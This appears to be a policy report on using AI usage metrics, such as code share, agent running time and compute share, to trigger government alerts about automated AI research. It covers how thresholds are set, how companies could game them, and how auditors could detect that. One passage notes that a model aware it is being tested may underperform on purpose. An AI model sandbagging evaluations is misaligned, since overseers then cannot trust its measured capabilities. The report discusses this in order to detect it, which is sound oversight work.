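A trigger based on how fast capabilities were growing would have had a similar problem. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and growth two to three times as fast. This acceleration started before agents were doing much research, so it was a poor sign that AI was speeding up its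 own development.

### Reading the signals at the time

By spring 2026, several of these thresholds had been crossed, yet well-informed observers still expected only a modest speedup. Todd thought it too early to say whether an acceleration had begun. He estimated that researchers had become about 1.6 times as productive, enough to make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt's best guess in April, published by Redwood Research, was a speedup of about 1.55 times for researchers, and Mowshowitz reports that he expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

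Those estimates now look low, though METR's figure is an average over about a year and doesn't show how much of the acceleration had happened by April. People who use AI at work did not foresee a sharp change either. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, but they forecast only 2.5 for March 2027.

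The observers also lacked some of the data, because Anthropic's figures for code per person in late 2025 became public only in June 2026. A quarterly reporting rule would have delivered them in January, when they might have cast doubt on the low estimates. They would not have shown how large the speedup was, since even the later eightfold figure is compatible with very different speedups.

Direct measurement of the pace came last. METR published its estimate in November 2026, 13 months after the change it identified. Some delay is unavoidable because it takes several models to see the pace. Suppose a company's benchmark index normally rises by one point a month and each model's score is uncertain by two points. If the pace doubles, scores will be two points above the old trend after two months, which could easily be noise. After six months they will be six points above it, which is hard to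 dismiss as noise. A trigger based on speedup is therefore likely to come months after the acceleration starts, even if the company reports everything promptly.

### How far one episode can go

All of this evidence comes from one acceleration at one company. METR did not estimate when OpenAI's progress sped up, so its assessment doesn't show whether OpenAI's running-time ratio rose above 1 before or after a similar speedup. Anthropic's series are also sparse. The published AL4 figures cover only February and August, so the share could have risen steadily between them or mostly in July.

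A single episode can't establish which signal usually comes first. If capability, usage and speed of progress changed in random order, capability would still come first a third of the time. Nearly everything at Anthropic was also growing in 2026, including its compute and revenue, so almost any series would seem to precede or follow the acceleration.

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Google reported code shares close to Anthropic's, but METR found a smaller speedup when it included models from all developers. This weakly suggests that a company can have a high code share without an acceleration as large as Anthropic's, although the benchmark index may score some companies' models differently.

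Companies could improve this evidence without waiting for another acceleration. They already have logs of code, agent running time and compute from 2024 onwards, and could use them to reconstruct monthly figures. With these figures from five or six developers, a government could check whether the companies whose usage rose first also sped up first.

### When usage warns first

Usage can give the earlier warning when tests are saturated. In spring 2026, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Todd guessed about 40 hours, based on the model's score on Anthropic's benchmark index. That is probably too high, since in November METR put much newer models at about one working week. But if he was right, the model crossed a 40-hour threshold about seven months before METR's tests could show it. In roughly the same period, Anthropic's code per person and its share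 of AL4 work rose steeply.

Usage metrics can also capture what many agents achieve together, whereas METR's time horizon measures one agent working alone. METR (2026) acknowledges that all its test tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration. Suppose a single agent fails at a two-month project, but 200 agents can complete it by dividing the work and checking each other's results. When the company adopted this method, its agents' running time would jump, but a test of one agent would show no change.

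The scale of internal use makes this plausible. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. But running time could also rise because 200 agents were repeating each other's mistakes, so such an alert would need a follow-up test of what the agents could do together.

Finally, staff may use a company's strongest model before outside testers see it. METR assessed Anthropic without access to its unreleased models, although staff could have been using them during the assessment. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's acceleration became clear only once the data included internal models. Usage logs would cover these models from the first day staff used them.

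Earlier access for testers would remove much of this advantage. In the spring, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, along with private information about how the companies used them. Regular access like this would let a government compare tests and usage of the same model, instead of tests of an old model with usage of a new one.

### Immediate adoption and a deliberate wait

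Capability tests give an earlier signal than usage metrics only because adoption takes time, and parts of adoption are now very quick. A company can switch its agents to a new model overnight while keeping the same tools, instructions and permissions. METR's time horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks, so the new model could be doing research before the test produces a result.

Changes in workflow are slower. Switching models doesn't by itself make researchers delegate larger tasks, and Anthropic took up to six months to go from doing almost no work at AL4 to doing a quarter of it there. If agents learn to review each other's code and staff get used to trusting new models quickly, that delay will shrink too. The time needed to train the next model will probably shrink less, so usage metrics could give some warning of faster progress even after they catch up with capability tests.

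A company can also lengthen the gap on purpose. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. He also proposed a legal waiting period for the industry, starting at 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

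A time horizon measurement takes about 14 days. If the wait before a model is used to develop its successors were also 14 days, and testers got the model on the first day, a government could have a result just before that work began, but it would have almost no time to respond. After a two-week test, a 60-day wait would leave more than six weeks to respond, and a 90-day wait would leave nearly eleven.

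Estimates of how much the wait would slow progress vary widely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six future generations of models to get 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. His calculation assumes no progress during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a smaller effect from the AI Futures Project's modelling. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

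The smaller figures are more plausible because research continues during the wait. Researchers would use the previous model, so they would always be about two weeks behind the newest one, and the 14-day waits would not simply add up with each generation. In August, most of the chips that OpenAI freed by restricting Astra went to other models, which also supports the smaller figures.

Because of this substitution, total agent use would probably not fall during the wait, but the increase from the new model would come later. Suppose a company's agents run for three hours per hour of human work with the old model and four with the new one. If the wait covers the first 14 days of a 30-day month, the monthly average is about 3.5 instead of 4. With a threshold of 3.8, the wait would postpone the alert to the following month, by which time the new model would have been doing research for more than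 two weeks.

The commitment also covers only capabilities research, so staff could use the new model for safety work from the first day. Even if the company kept its promise, a count of all its agents could rise during the wait, while a count limited to capabilities research would show no use of the new model. Work that serves both purposes, such as fixing the software that trains models, would be difficult to classify. As Amodei words it, the wait also begins only after training, so it does not clearly cover the use of partly trained versions. A government that relied on the 14 days would need to know when training ended and when staff first used any version of the model for research.

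## Absolute and proportional thresholds

A usage-based alert can have an absolute threshold, such as 10,000 agents, or a proportional one, such as half of research compute. The absolute quantity reflects how much research AI could do, while the share reflects how far AI has replaced people. A company can be high on one and low on the other, so the choice of threshold largely determines which companies trigger an alert.

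### Two firms and two limits

Suppose AI agents use 400 of firm A's 4,000 units of research compute (10%) and 45 of firm B's 50 units (90%). These figures include the experiments agents start, and people direct the rest. An absolute threshold of 100 units would trigger an alert only for firm A, while a proportional threshold of 50% would trigger one only for firm B.

A is much more likely than B to advance the frontier, because it has 80 times as much research compute. Under Kwa's weights for labour and compute, B would need about 36 times A's effective labour to match its pace. Those weights may not hold across such a large gap, but B would clearly need a very large advantage in labour.

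However, A may be advancing the frontier mainly through human work, since people still direct nine tenths of its compute. A exceeds the limit partly because it is big. A firm with 20,000 units that let agents direct only 1% of them would also exceed the 100-unit limit.

B, by contrast, matters because its staff may no longer understand much of the research they are responsible for. B could also show larger companies that research can be done with very few people. If A copied B's methods, its agents would go from 400 units to 3,600 without A buying any more chips.

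Now suppose A doubles everything, including its staff. Its agents use 800 of 8,000 units, which is still 10%, but they can do about twice as much research. A proportional threshold would not detect this growth, and neither would an absolute threshold of 100 units, which A had already passed.

### How each form ages

Companies quickly exceed thresholds set at a fixed quantity. Median token use among OpenAI researchers rose 56-fold in seven months. At that rate, a company at a tenth of a token limit would reach the limit in four months.

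The training-compute thresholds in existing AI law have the same problem on a slower timescale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts these static limits with the training compute of frontier systems, which has doubled about every six months. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and how many would be within a factor of ten of the largest model so far. They projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

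| Year | Total models above 10²⁵ operations by year end | Added during the year | Models released that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 15 |

These are median forecasts, and the third column is the difference between successive totals. The 90% interval for the 2028 total is wide, from 103 to 306. Some of the models would also not be subject to EU law, since their developers may release them only in other countries. Still, the number of new models covered by the fixed limit rises each year, while the number covered by the relative limit stays about the same.

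Efficiency gains make a fixed limit obsolete in a different way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If agents come to need half as much compute for the same work, a limit of 100 units allows twice as much research before triggering an alert. A government would have to lower the limit to 50 units to be alerted at the same amount of research, but it might have to raise the limit to keep the number of alerts manageable.

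A proportional threshold becomes less useful as the share it tracks approaches 100%. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 63% of output tokens at organisations using OpenAI's tools and 16.5% among individual users, well below its 99.8% share inside OpenAI. A government could still learn a lot from the share at ordinary businesses, but the share has almost no room to rise at OpenAI, where an alert would matter most.

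The last few percentage points may also matter more than all the earlier ones. Chan and colleagues warn that one remaining human task, such as setting the research direction, could hold back progress even after AI does nearly everything else. Automating that task could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

### Indexing the limit

A regulator can keep a threshold current by tying it to the leading company. Kumar and Manning describe such a rule for training, in which a regulator would take the largest model at the start of a three-month period and apply requirements to any new model with at least a tenth of its training compute. The equivalent rule for agents would require a report from any company whose agents used at least a tenth as much compute as the heaviest user's agents.

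A proportional threshold would keep the number of reporting companies fairly stable, but it would be a poor trigger for alerts. If every company's agents used ten times as much compute next year, the same companies would be above the threshold and no new alert would follow. Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends partly on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the frontier. The absolute amount surely matters for the pace of research. A company also couldn't calculate its own threshold without knowing how much compute the leading company's agents use, which the leader would want to keep secret.

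It makes more sense to index the limit to the technology than to how much companies use it. A regulator could convert chip-hours to a standard chip and lower the limit as agents need less compute for a fixed set of tasks. The limit would then represent roughly the same amount of research from year to year, and a real increase in agents' work would still cross it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating both accounting standards and thresholds. If the definition of agents' compute changed, companies could report one quarter under the old and new definitions so that officials did not mistake the change for growth.

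### Growth-rate triggers and ratios

A growth-rate trigger requires an alert when a figure rises by a set factor, such as a doubling within a quarter, whatever its level. Training compute normally doubles in six months, so a doubling within a quarter would be a clear break from the trend. The same trigger applied to agents would have fired almost continuously, because the 56-fold rise in OpenAI's figures averages 5.6-fold a quarter.

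Growth-rate triggers also need a minimum size, or a start-up that went from two agents to four would have to alert the government. They can miss a large rise spread evenly over time. For example, a trigger set at a doubling within one quarter would miss a company whose agent compute grows by 90% every quarter, even though that compute would be 13 times as high after a year.

A ladder of thresholds avoids that gap. The first alert comes at 100 units, the next at 200, then 400, 800 and so on without limit. Firm A, at 400 units, would have sent three alerts and would send a fourth when its use doubled. Officials could tell how fast use is growing from the time between alerts. If agent compute doubled every month, a company would send 12 alerts a year, which is probably too many, but setting each threshold at four times the previous one would halve that number.

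To measure how much agents are replacing people, a ratio of agents' work to human work is better than agents' share of all work. The ratio has no ceiling, and neither does the ratio of AI-written to human-written code. OpenAI's running-time ratio rose from 3.1 to 5.7, but the increase looks much smaller as agents' share of total hours worked, which rose from 76% to 85%.

Like a share, the ratio stays the same if a company doubles both its agents and its staff, so it doesn't capture that growth. It doubles if the company dismisses half its researchers, even if its agents do no more work. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, suggested a similar figure, the ratio of research spending on compute to research spending on labour, which has the same weaknesses as capital share.

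### Size gates in existing AI law

AI laws already use size to decide which companies have duties. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, has two thresholds. According to the National Law Review, the first covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The second covers those developers whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers who exceed both thresholds have the full set of duties, while those who exceed only the compute threshold have a lighter set, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

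Usage-based alerts could use this tiered design without the revenue threshold. Internal deployment earns no revenue, so a company with billions from investors and no products could automate its research while its revenue stayed below $500 million. The threshold also takes effect late, because a company that passes it early in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028. If the company's use of agents doubled every three months, that use would grow 16-fold in a year.

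Training compute is a better indicator of size, but it doesn't reliably show how much a company uses AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime it covers bases duties on training compute, and none bases them on inference compute, which is needed to run agents. It also describes how a developer can get frontier capabilities from a smaller training run by using more compute for inference. In its example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴. Such a developer could run a huge number of agents without reaching a training compute threshold.

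An earlier US rule came closer to a threshold suited to AI agents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required cloud companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with fast networking. Under the assumptions used earlier to count agents, that is about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to run roughly 80,000 agents. A threshold based on capacity would cover a company regardless of how it used its chips.

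*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk. It recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter for closer scrutiny and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on them. A similar two-step approach would suit a usage-based alert. A rough size threshold would determine who has to measure agent use, and a more specific figure would determine when an alert is due.

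### Who updates the number

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10²⁶ threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. In practice, governments have found it hard to change such thresholds, even where they have the power to.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by itself, through a delegated act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. Nine months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass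 the threshold in the coming months.

If a fixed threshold is outdated, officials may get more cases than they can handle. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began in August. If all 77 models in the median forecast for the end of 2026 were in scope, there would be about two for each member of staff.

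California's legislators kept more control over the definitions. Amendments that a California Assembly committee proposed to SB 1047, which was later vetoed, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer", according to a California Assembly analysis. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology instead reviews the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

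A yearly review might be fast enough for training compute, but the use of agents can change drastically in a year. A threshold that adjusts automatically, or a ladder of thresholds that needs no adjustment, would suit usage metrics better than a number that officials have to revise.

Under the California statute, the department should also look for a definition that ideally lets developers tell in advance whether they are covered, is simple to apply, and can be verified by outsiders. Agents' share of research compute meets these criteria poorly, because a company learns the figure only afterwards, has to classify its workloads to get it, and holds nearly all the evidence. Total computing capacity meets them much better, which is another reason to use it for the gate.

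### Combining size and share

The simplest combined rule triggers an alert only when a company exceeds a size threshold and a share threshold at the same time. The table compares this rule with each threshold used alone, for the two firms. The changes occur within one quarter.

| Situation | Agents use over 100 units | Agents' share over 50% | Agents' use doubled in the quarter | Over 1,000 units in total and agents' share over 25% |
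|---|---|---|---|---|
| A today (400 of 4,000) | Yes | No | No | No |
| B today (45 of 50) | No | Yes | No | No |
| A doubles everything (800 of 8,000) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A gives agents more of its compute (1,600 of 4,000) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B grows tenfold (450 of 500) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The combined rule excludes small automated firms and big firms that use agents lightly, so it would produce few false alarms. But it misses A's doubling, and it misses B even after B has grown and its agents use more compute than A's do today.

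A better combination would put the gate at 100 units of agents' compute. Above it, either the ladder or a limit on the ratio of agents' running time to human working time could trigger an alert. The ladder would detect growth in what agents can do, and the ratio would detect agents replacing human work. A firm with less than 100 units of research compute in total could not reach the gate, so it wouldn't have to measure its agents' use. B would be exempt today but covered once it grew.

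### Details that decide whether an alert fires

Two companies with the same threshold and the same agent usage can get different results if the rule doesn't specify how to calculate usage. Suppose a company runs 50,000 agents on one day of a 30-day month and 5,000 on each of the others. Its peak is 50,000 and its mean is 6,500, so it crosses a threshold of 10,000 if it reports the peak but not if it reports the mean. The mean is a better measure of how much work the agents did, but the peak is also worth reporting because it shows how many agents the company can run at once.

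Longer averaging periods smooth out odd weeks but delay the alert. If agents' use doubles every month, a three-month average is 42% below the latest month's figure, and a 12-month average is 83% below it. Monthly averages therefore suit quantities, while shares may need quarterly averages to smooth out the effect of large training runs.

The Astra episode at OpenAI showed why a compute-share rule has to cover all of a company's models, and other kinds of threshold have to as well. A growth-rate trigger for a single model would fire at every launch, since use of a new model starts from zero, while a company that divided its agents among three models might never reach a quantity limit set for one.

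Whether the figure covers the whole company or only research can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose 2,000 researchers have 5.7 agent-workdays for each of their own workdays, and 6,000 other employees have one. The research division would exceed a limit of 4, but the company as a whole would not, because its ratio is about 2.2. Growth also differs between departments. At OpenAI, median use rose 56-fold in research, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. An alert about AI research should use the research figure, but that figure has to include the engineers who build and run training systems, whatever their department is called. It should also include affiliated companies, as SB 53 does for revenue.

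Finally, a figure that hovers around the threshold can trigger repeated alerts. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the monthly shares are 48, 51, 49, 52, 47 and 53%. The share rises above the threshold three times in six months, so the company sends three alerts about essentially the same situation. A lower exit level prevents this. If the alert stays in force until the share falls below 40%, the company sends only one.

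The gap between the two levels should be wider than the normal month-to-month variation, but not so wide that a company remains under alert long after its use has fallen. Requiring two consecutive months above the limit would also reduce repeat alerts, but with these figures it would prevent any alert, and when use is growing fast it would delay the alert by a month. A ladder avoids repeat alerts if each step triggers one only the first time a company reaches it.

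## How the figures can be inflated or kept down

At present, companies and their staff mostly benefit from high AI use. Investors see it as a sign of growth, managers often see it as a sign of a good employee, and it helps sell the product. Axios reports that OpenAI presents its own use of Codex as an example of how customers might work once cost, access, training and buy-in are mostly no longer obstacles. A reporting duty would reverse the company's incentive, because a low figure would let it avoid government attention.

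### Contests to use the most AI

In 2025 and 2026 several technology companies ranked staff by how many tokens they used, and many staff responded by using more, a habit that became known as tokenmaxxing. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying something is wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 isn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

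A Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use, called Claudeonomics, that covered more than 85,000 staff. They used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Munis (2026) in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average, and some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, values the total at $900 million at Anthropic's API prices, though Meta probably paid much less. Meta engineers told him that the top users were producing throwaway work. The leaderboard was taken down two days after the story broke. Meta says the employee chose to remove it, while Gergely says Meta removed it.

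A Microsoft engineer who was afraid of seeming to use too little AI told Gergely how they inflate their usage figures. The engineer asks the AI questions that the documentation already answers, has it prototype features nobody will build, and gives it jobs that would be faster by hand. Microsoft's dashboards also track the share of code written by AI, so staff have a reason to raise that figure too.

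Salesforce expected staff to spend at least $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool, and let them look up what their colleagues spent. Many aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even though nobody has more work to do.

Amazon's staff ran trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard called KiroRank. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that Amazon had told them their ranking would not affect performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching it. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon closed the leaderboard on May 29, 2026, according to the Miami Herald, and said it had served its purpose.

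Shopify, which built perhaps the first such leaderboard in 2025, handled it better. It renamed the page a usage dashboard, and its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are working on. It also cuts off anyone whose spending jumps within a day until they confirm that the increase was intentional. This has caught runaway agents, which can inflate a usage figure unintentionally.

By summer, many companies had begun limiting AI use because of its cost. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months (Fortune, 2026), then set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). AT&T, Meta and Walmart are also limiting use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). A fall in token use at such a company may only mean that staff have stopped wasting tokens.

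### Today's figures as a baseline

The reports of padding concern Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, not OpenAI or Anthropic. But OpenAI also has a leaderboard, and its heaviest user processed 210 billion tokens in one week of March, according to The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026). Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write. That removes the most obvious incentive to pad, though staff may still feel some pressure when their employer keeps publicising the figure.

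The effect of padding depends on the statistic. A few enthusiasts barely affect the median researcher's spending, but they can add a lot to total running time, which OpenAI uses to calculate its ratio of agent work to human work. A minimum target like Salesforce's would raise the median too.

If a government used inflated figures to set a threshold, the threshold would be too high. OpenAI's ratio was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher in October. A rule might require an alert at twice that level, or 11.4. If a quarter of October's running time was padding, useful work accounted for about 4.3 of the 5.7. If the company dropped the padding when the rule took effect, useful agent work could grow to about 2.7 times its October level before an alert was due.

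It would therefore be better to calculate the baseline from logs that predate the rule, after removing work that nobody used. Those logs may contain padding, but companies had little reason to hide anything. A government should also expect a rule to cause some real change in AI use. Anthropic says its measurements would shift if companies coordinated on slowing the frontier. A company that runs fewer agents to stay below a threshold isn't gaming the metric, and slower automation may be what the government wanted.

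### How a company could lower each figure

The methods below are hypothetical. Nobody has publicly documented an AI company disguising its AI use to avoid scrutiny, and companies have little reason to hide it until they are required to report it.

Code share is easy to lower because it depends on who submits the code. In the earlier example, agents wrote 168,000 of the 200,000 lines that a firm merged in a month. If staff submitted 40,000 of those lines from their own accounts without noting that agents wrote them, AI's share would fall from 84% to 64%. The firm could also count automatically generated code as human, as Anthropic's published figure in effect does.

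The share of work at AL4, where AI leads and a person supervises, depends on who makes the decisions. A company could require a person to make a nominal choice halfway through each task, which might move the task down to AL3. It could also show the judge model less of the evidence. High agreement between the judge model and the staff would not reveal either tactic if the staff rated the same tasks from the same evidence.

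A count of agents falls if the company merges them. The researcher in the earlier example had two agents, one of which started 12 subagents that each spent ten minutes reading a log file. If that agent read the files itself, one at a time, the peak would drop from 14 to two, but total running time would stay the same. If the 12 still worked in parallel but the software recorded them as one session, two hours of running time would appear as ten minutes.

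The ratio of agent time to human time also depends on who counts as a researcher. If 2,000 researchers each have 5.7 agent-workdays per workday, and the company also counts 1,000 support staff who each have one, the ratio falls to 4.1. OpenAI already defines researchers broadly.

The compute figure depends most on how the work is labeled. In the earlier example, agents and the experiments they launched used 28 of 100 units of research compute. The company could cut the agents' share to 20% by labeling ten of those 28 units as product testing and removing them from the research total. Formal approvals could lower the share further. If a rule credits an experiment to an agent only when no person approved it, one manager could approve every experiment in bulk once a week. All 18 units of experiments would then count as human-directed, leaving the agents with 10%.

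A company could also keep its figures down by moving work to where it isn't counted. A contractor might run the agents and deliver finished code, or an affiliate in another country might do the same. The work could even stay inside the company, on a platform the count doesn't cover. Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents and OpenAI's usage figures already have gaps of this kind.

### When the tools change

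Those gaps can arise without any intention to mislead, because old measurements can miss some AI use when tools change. Anthropic (2026) had this problem with its Economic Index, which studies how customers use Claude. By June 2026, chat transcripts no longer fully captured that use, so the company began sampling data at a higher rate and added a new classifier for the output of each conversation.

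An honest company would also have to revise its list of tasks as the work changes, and some revisions would lower the figure. An official could check for gaming by asking the company to apply the new definition to its old data. If the whole series shifts by a similar amount, the change is probably innocent. It is more suspicious if the new definition lowers the figure mainly in the month when the company would have crossed the threshold. Honest revisions should also raise the figure about as often as they lower it, though this pattern could take years to appear at one company.

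### Gaming a capability test

Capability-based triggers don't depend on how staff behave, but a company that runs its own tests can still influence the score. It could give the model few tokens or outdated tools and then truthfully report that the model failed. It could also run the test several times and report only the lowest score. If a model's true score is 50% and each run has a standard error of five points, the lowest of four runs will average about 45%.

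Companies currently have an incentive to report high scores. Chan and colleagues expect them to publish strong results for marketing and recruiting and perhaps leave out weak ones. Some tests use material from public sources such as GitHub and published papers. If that material gets into a model's training data, the model will look more capable than it is. Under a capability-based trigger, the inflated scores would cause false alarms, and the company would have a strong reason to point out the error.

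A model that recognises that it is being tested may also do badly on purpose, even if the company wants an accurate result. Giving it more tokens or better tools would not solve that.

Usage data can help expose a score that is too low. Models normally do better on benchmarks than in companies' internal work, as Naam found. If a company's model did worse on an official test than on everyday research tasks of similar length, the test result would be suspect. An outside tester with private tasks would make most of these tricks harder, but the company could still hand over a weaker version of the model.

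### What outsiders could detect

A false figure is easiest to spot when it conflicts with another figure that the company can't easily change. In the code example, the company's total output stays at 200,000 lines while the amount written by people appears to rise from 32,000 lines to 72,000. If headcount and spending on agents haven't changed, this would mean that people are writing more than twice as much code by hand as before, which is hard to believe.

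OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check of this kind. Median daily spending on inference per researcher rose from about $150 in June to $600 in late August, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026). In roughly the same period, total running time rose from about one agent-workday per human workday to 3.1. Spending rose fourfold and running time about threefold, so the two series broadly agree. Most of the increase in spending came after late July, and Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Without that explanation, the sudden rise might look like padding or a change of definition.

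Some of this information is available without the company's help. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties start by estimating headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources. Outsiders can also estimate electricity use, which could reveal a data centre missing from the company's reports but not smaller omissions or misclassified work. Agents' inference was perhaps 4% of OpenAI's compute in August, by the rough calculation given earlier. If the company left half of that out of its reports, its total would be 2% too low, far less than the error in any outside estimate. Relabelling agents' work as product testing wouldn't change the total at all.

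A company's statements to investors are a stronger check on the figures it gives the government, because it wants to impress investors. If it told shareholders that AI wrote more than 90% of its code but told the government 60%, it would have to explain the difference.

The speed of a company's progress provides another check on its usage figures, because even a company that hides its agents can't easily hide improvements in the models it releases. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration relied mainly on benchmark scores, so disguising AI use would not have lowered it. However, the estimate's margin of error is so wide that it could only raise suspicion about a very low usage figure, not correct it.

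Outsiders would find the use of contractors and bulk approvals hardest to detect, because the evidence is in invoices and approval logs that only someone with audit powers could demand. One sign of manipulation would be a company's ratio levelling off just below the threshold while its spending on inference kept rising. This would be more revealing than a cluster of different companies' figures just below the threshold. Bank regulators look for such clusters to catch structuring, but half a dozen companies are too few for that method to work well.

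### Which figures are hardest to fake

The table ranks the figures by how easily a company could lower them without changing what its agents do, starting with the easiest. The order is a rough judgment, since nobody has tested these methods in practice.

| Figure | How to lower it | Cost to the company | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak number of agents | Merge sessions or run subagents in turn | A change of settings | Tokens stay the same |
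| Share of work at AL4 | Add nominal human decisions | A little staff time | Decisions that take seconds |
| Experiments credited to agents | Approve them in bulk | A little staff time | One person approving hundreds at once |
| Score on the company's own capability test | Use weak tools or few tokens | One poor test | Better results in everyday work |
| Code share | Submit agents' code from staff accounts | New habits for many staff, any of whom could report it | Implausible human output |
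| Agents' running time | Move agents to an uncounted platform or a contractor | Disruption, and access for outsiders to secret work | Spending on inference or contractors |
| Agents' inference in chip-hours | Relabel whole groups of machines, or move the work elsewhere | False records that must still add up to the company's total | Machine logs and bills |
| Total computing capacity | Conceal a data centre | Enormous | Power supply and chip purchases |

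The order would be different for inflation, because staff can raise code share with a batch of throwaway scripts, while longer running time costs money. If OpenAI has 2,000 researchers who each use $3,000 of inference a day, as guessed earlier, one extra agent-workday for each of them would cost it nearly $2 million a day at API prices. Running a cheap model on pointless work would cost much less, which is another reason to look at tokens and spending alongside hours.

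Agents' share of compute is harder to fake if it excludes the experiments they launch. A rule could base its threshold on this narrower share and require companies to report the experiments separately, with the approval records.

The ratio of agent time to human time is fairly hard to manipulate if the rule defines who counts as a researcher and the company also reports agents' inference in chip-hours. Merging sessions would lower only the recorded running time, and relabelling machines would lower only the reported chip-hours. To lower both without using agents less, the company would have to falsify two sets of records consistently or move the work to a contractor, who would then know about it.

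## What volume-based reporting rules in other fields show

Governments already require reports on large volumes of cash, toxic chemicals, online users and share trading. These rules have the same two problems as usage-based alerts: a large volume isn't harmful in itself, and someone has to decide how to count it.

| Regime | Threshold | Who counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US currency transaction reports | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | Banks, casinos and other financial firms | A report goes into a database that investigators can search |
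| US Toxics Release Inventory | 25,000 pounds of a chemical manufactured or processed in a year, or 10,000 pounds otherwise used; far less for persistent toxins | The industrial site | The site reports its releases, and the government publishes them |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | The platform, though the European Commission can use other data | The platform gets extra duties and pays a yearly fee |
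| US large-trader rule | 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month | The trader | The trader gets an identification number, and brokers keep records for the regulator |

### Cash reports that few people open

US banks have had to report large cash transactions since 1972. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury, and list the people and accounts involved. A report doesn't start an investigation by itself. Investigators mostly search the reports for people they already suspect, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

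Banks filed 84% of the 20.9 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. FinCEN estimates that each report takes about eight minutes, which GAO converts to a cost of about $3.40. Several bankers put the cost at $10 to $81 per report, because staff check the reports before filing them. The yearly total would be about $71 million at $3.40 per report and $1.7 billion at $81. Banks may exempt some regular business customers, but large banks rarely do, because filing costs less than documenting why a customer is exempt.

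Investigators used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the 167 million reports from 2014 to 2023. The figure is imprecise because investigators can read some details without opening a report, and can download thousands of reports without reading any. But GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993) had already found that agencies were not taking full advantage of the reports.

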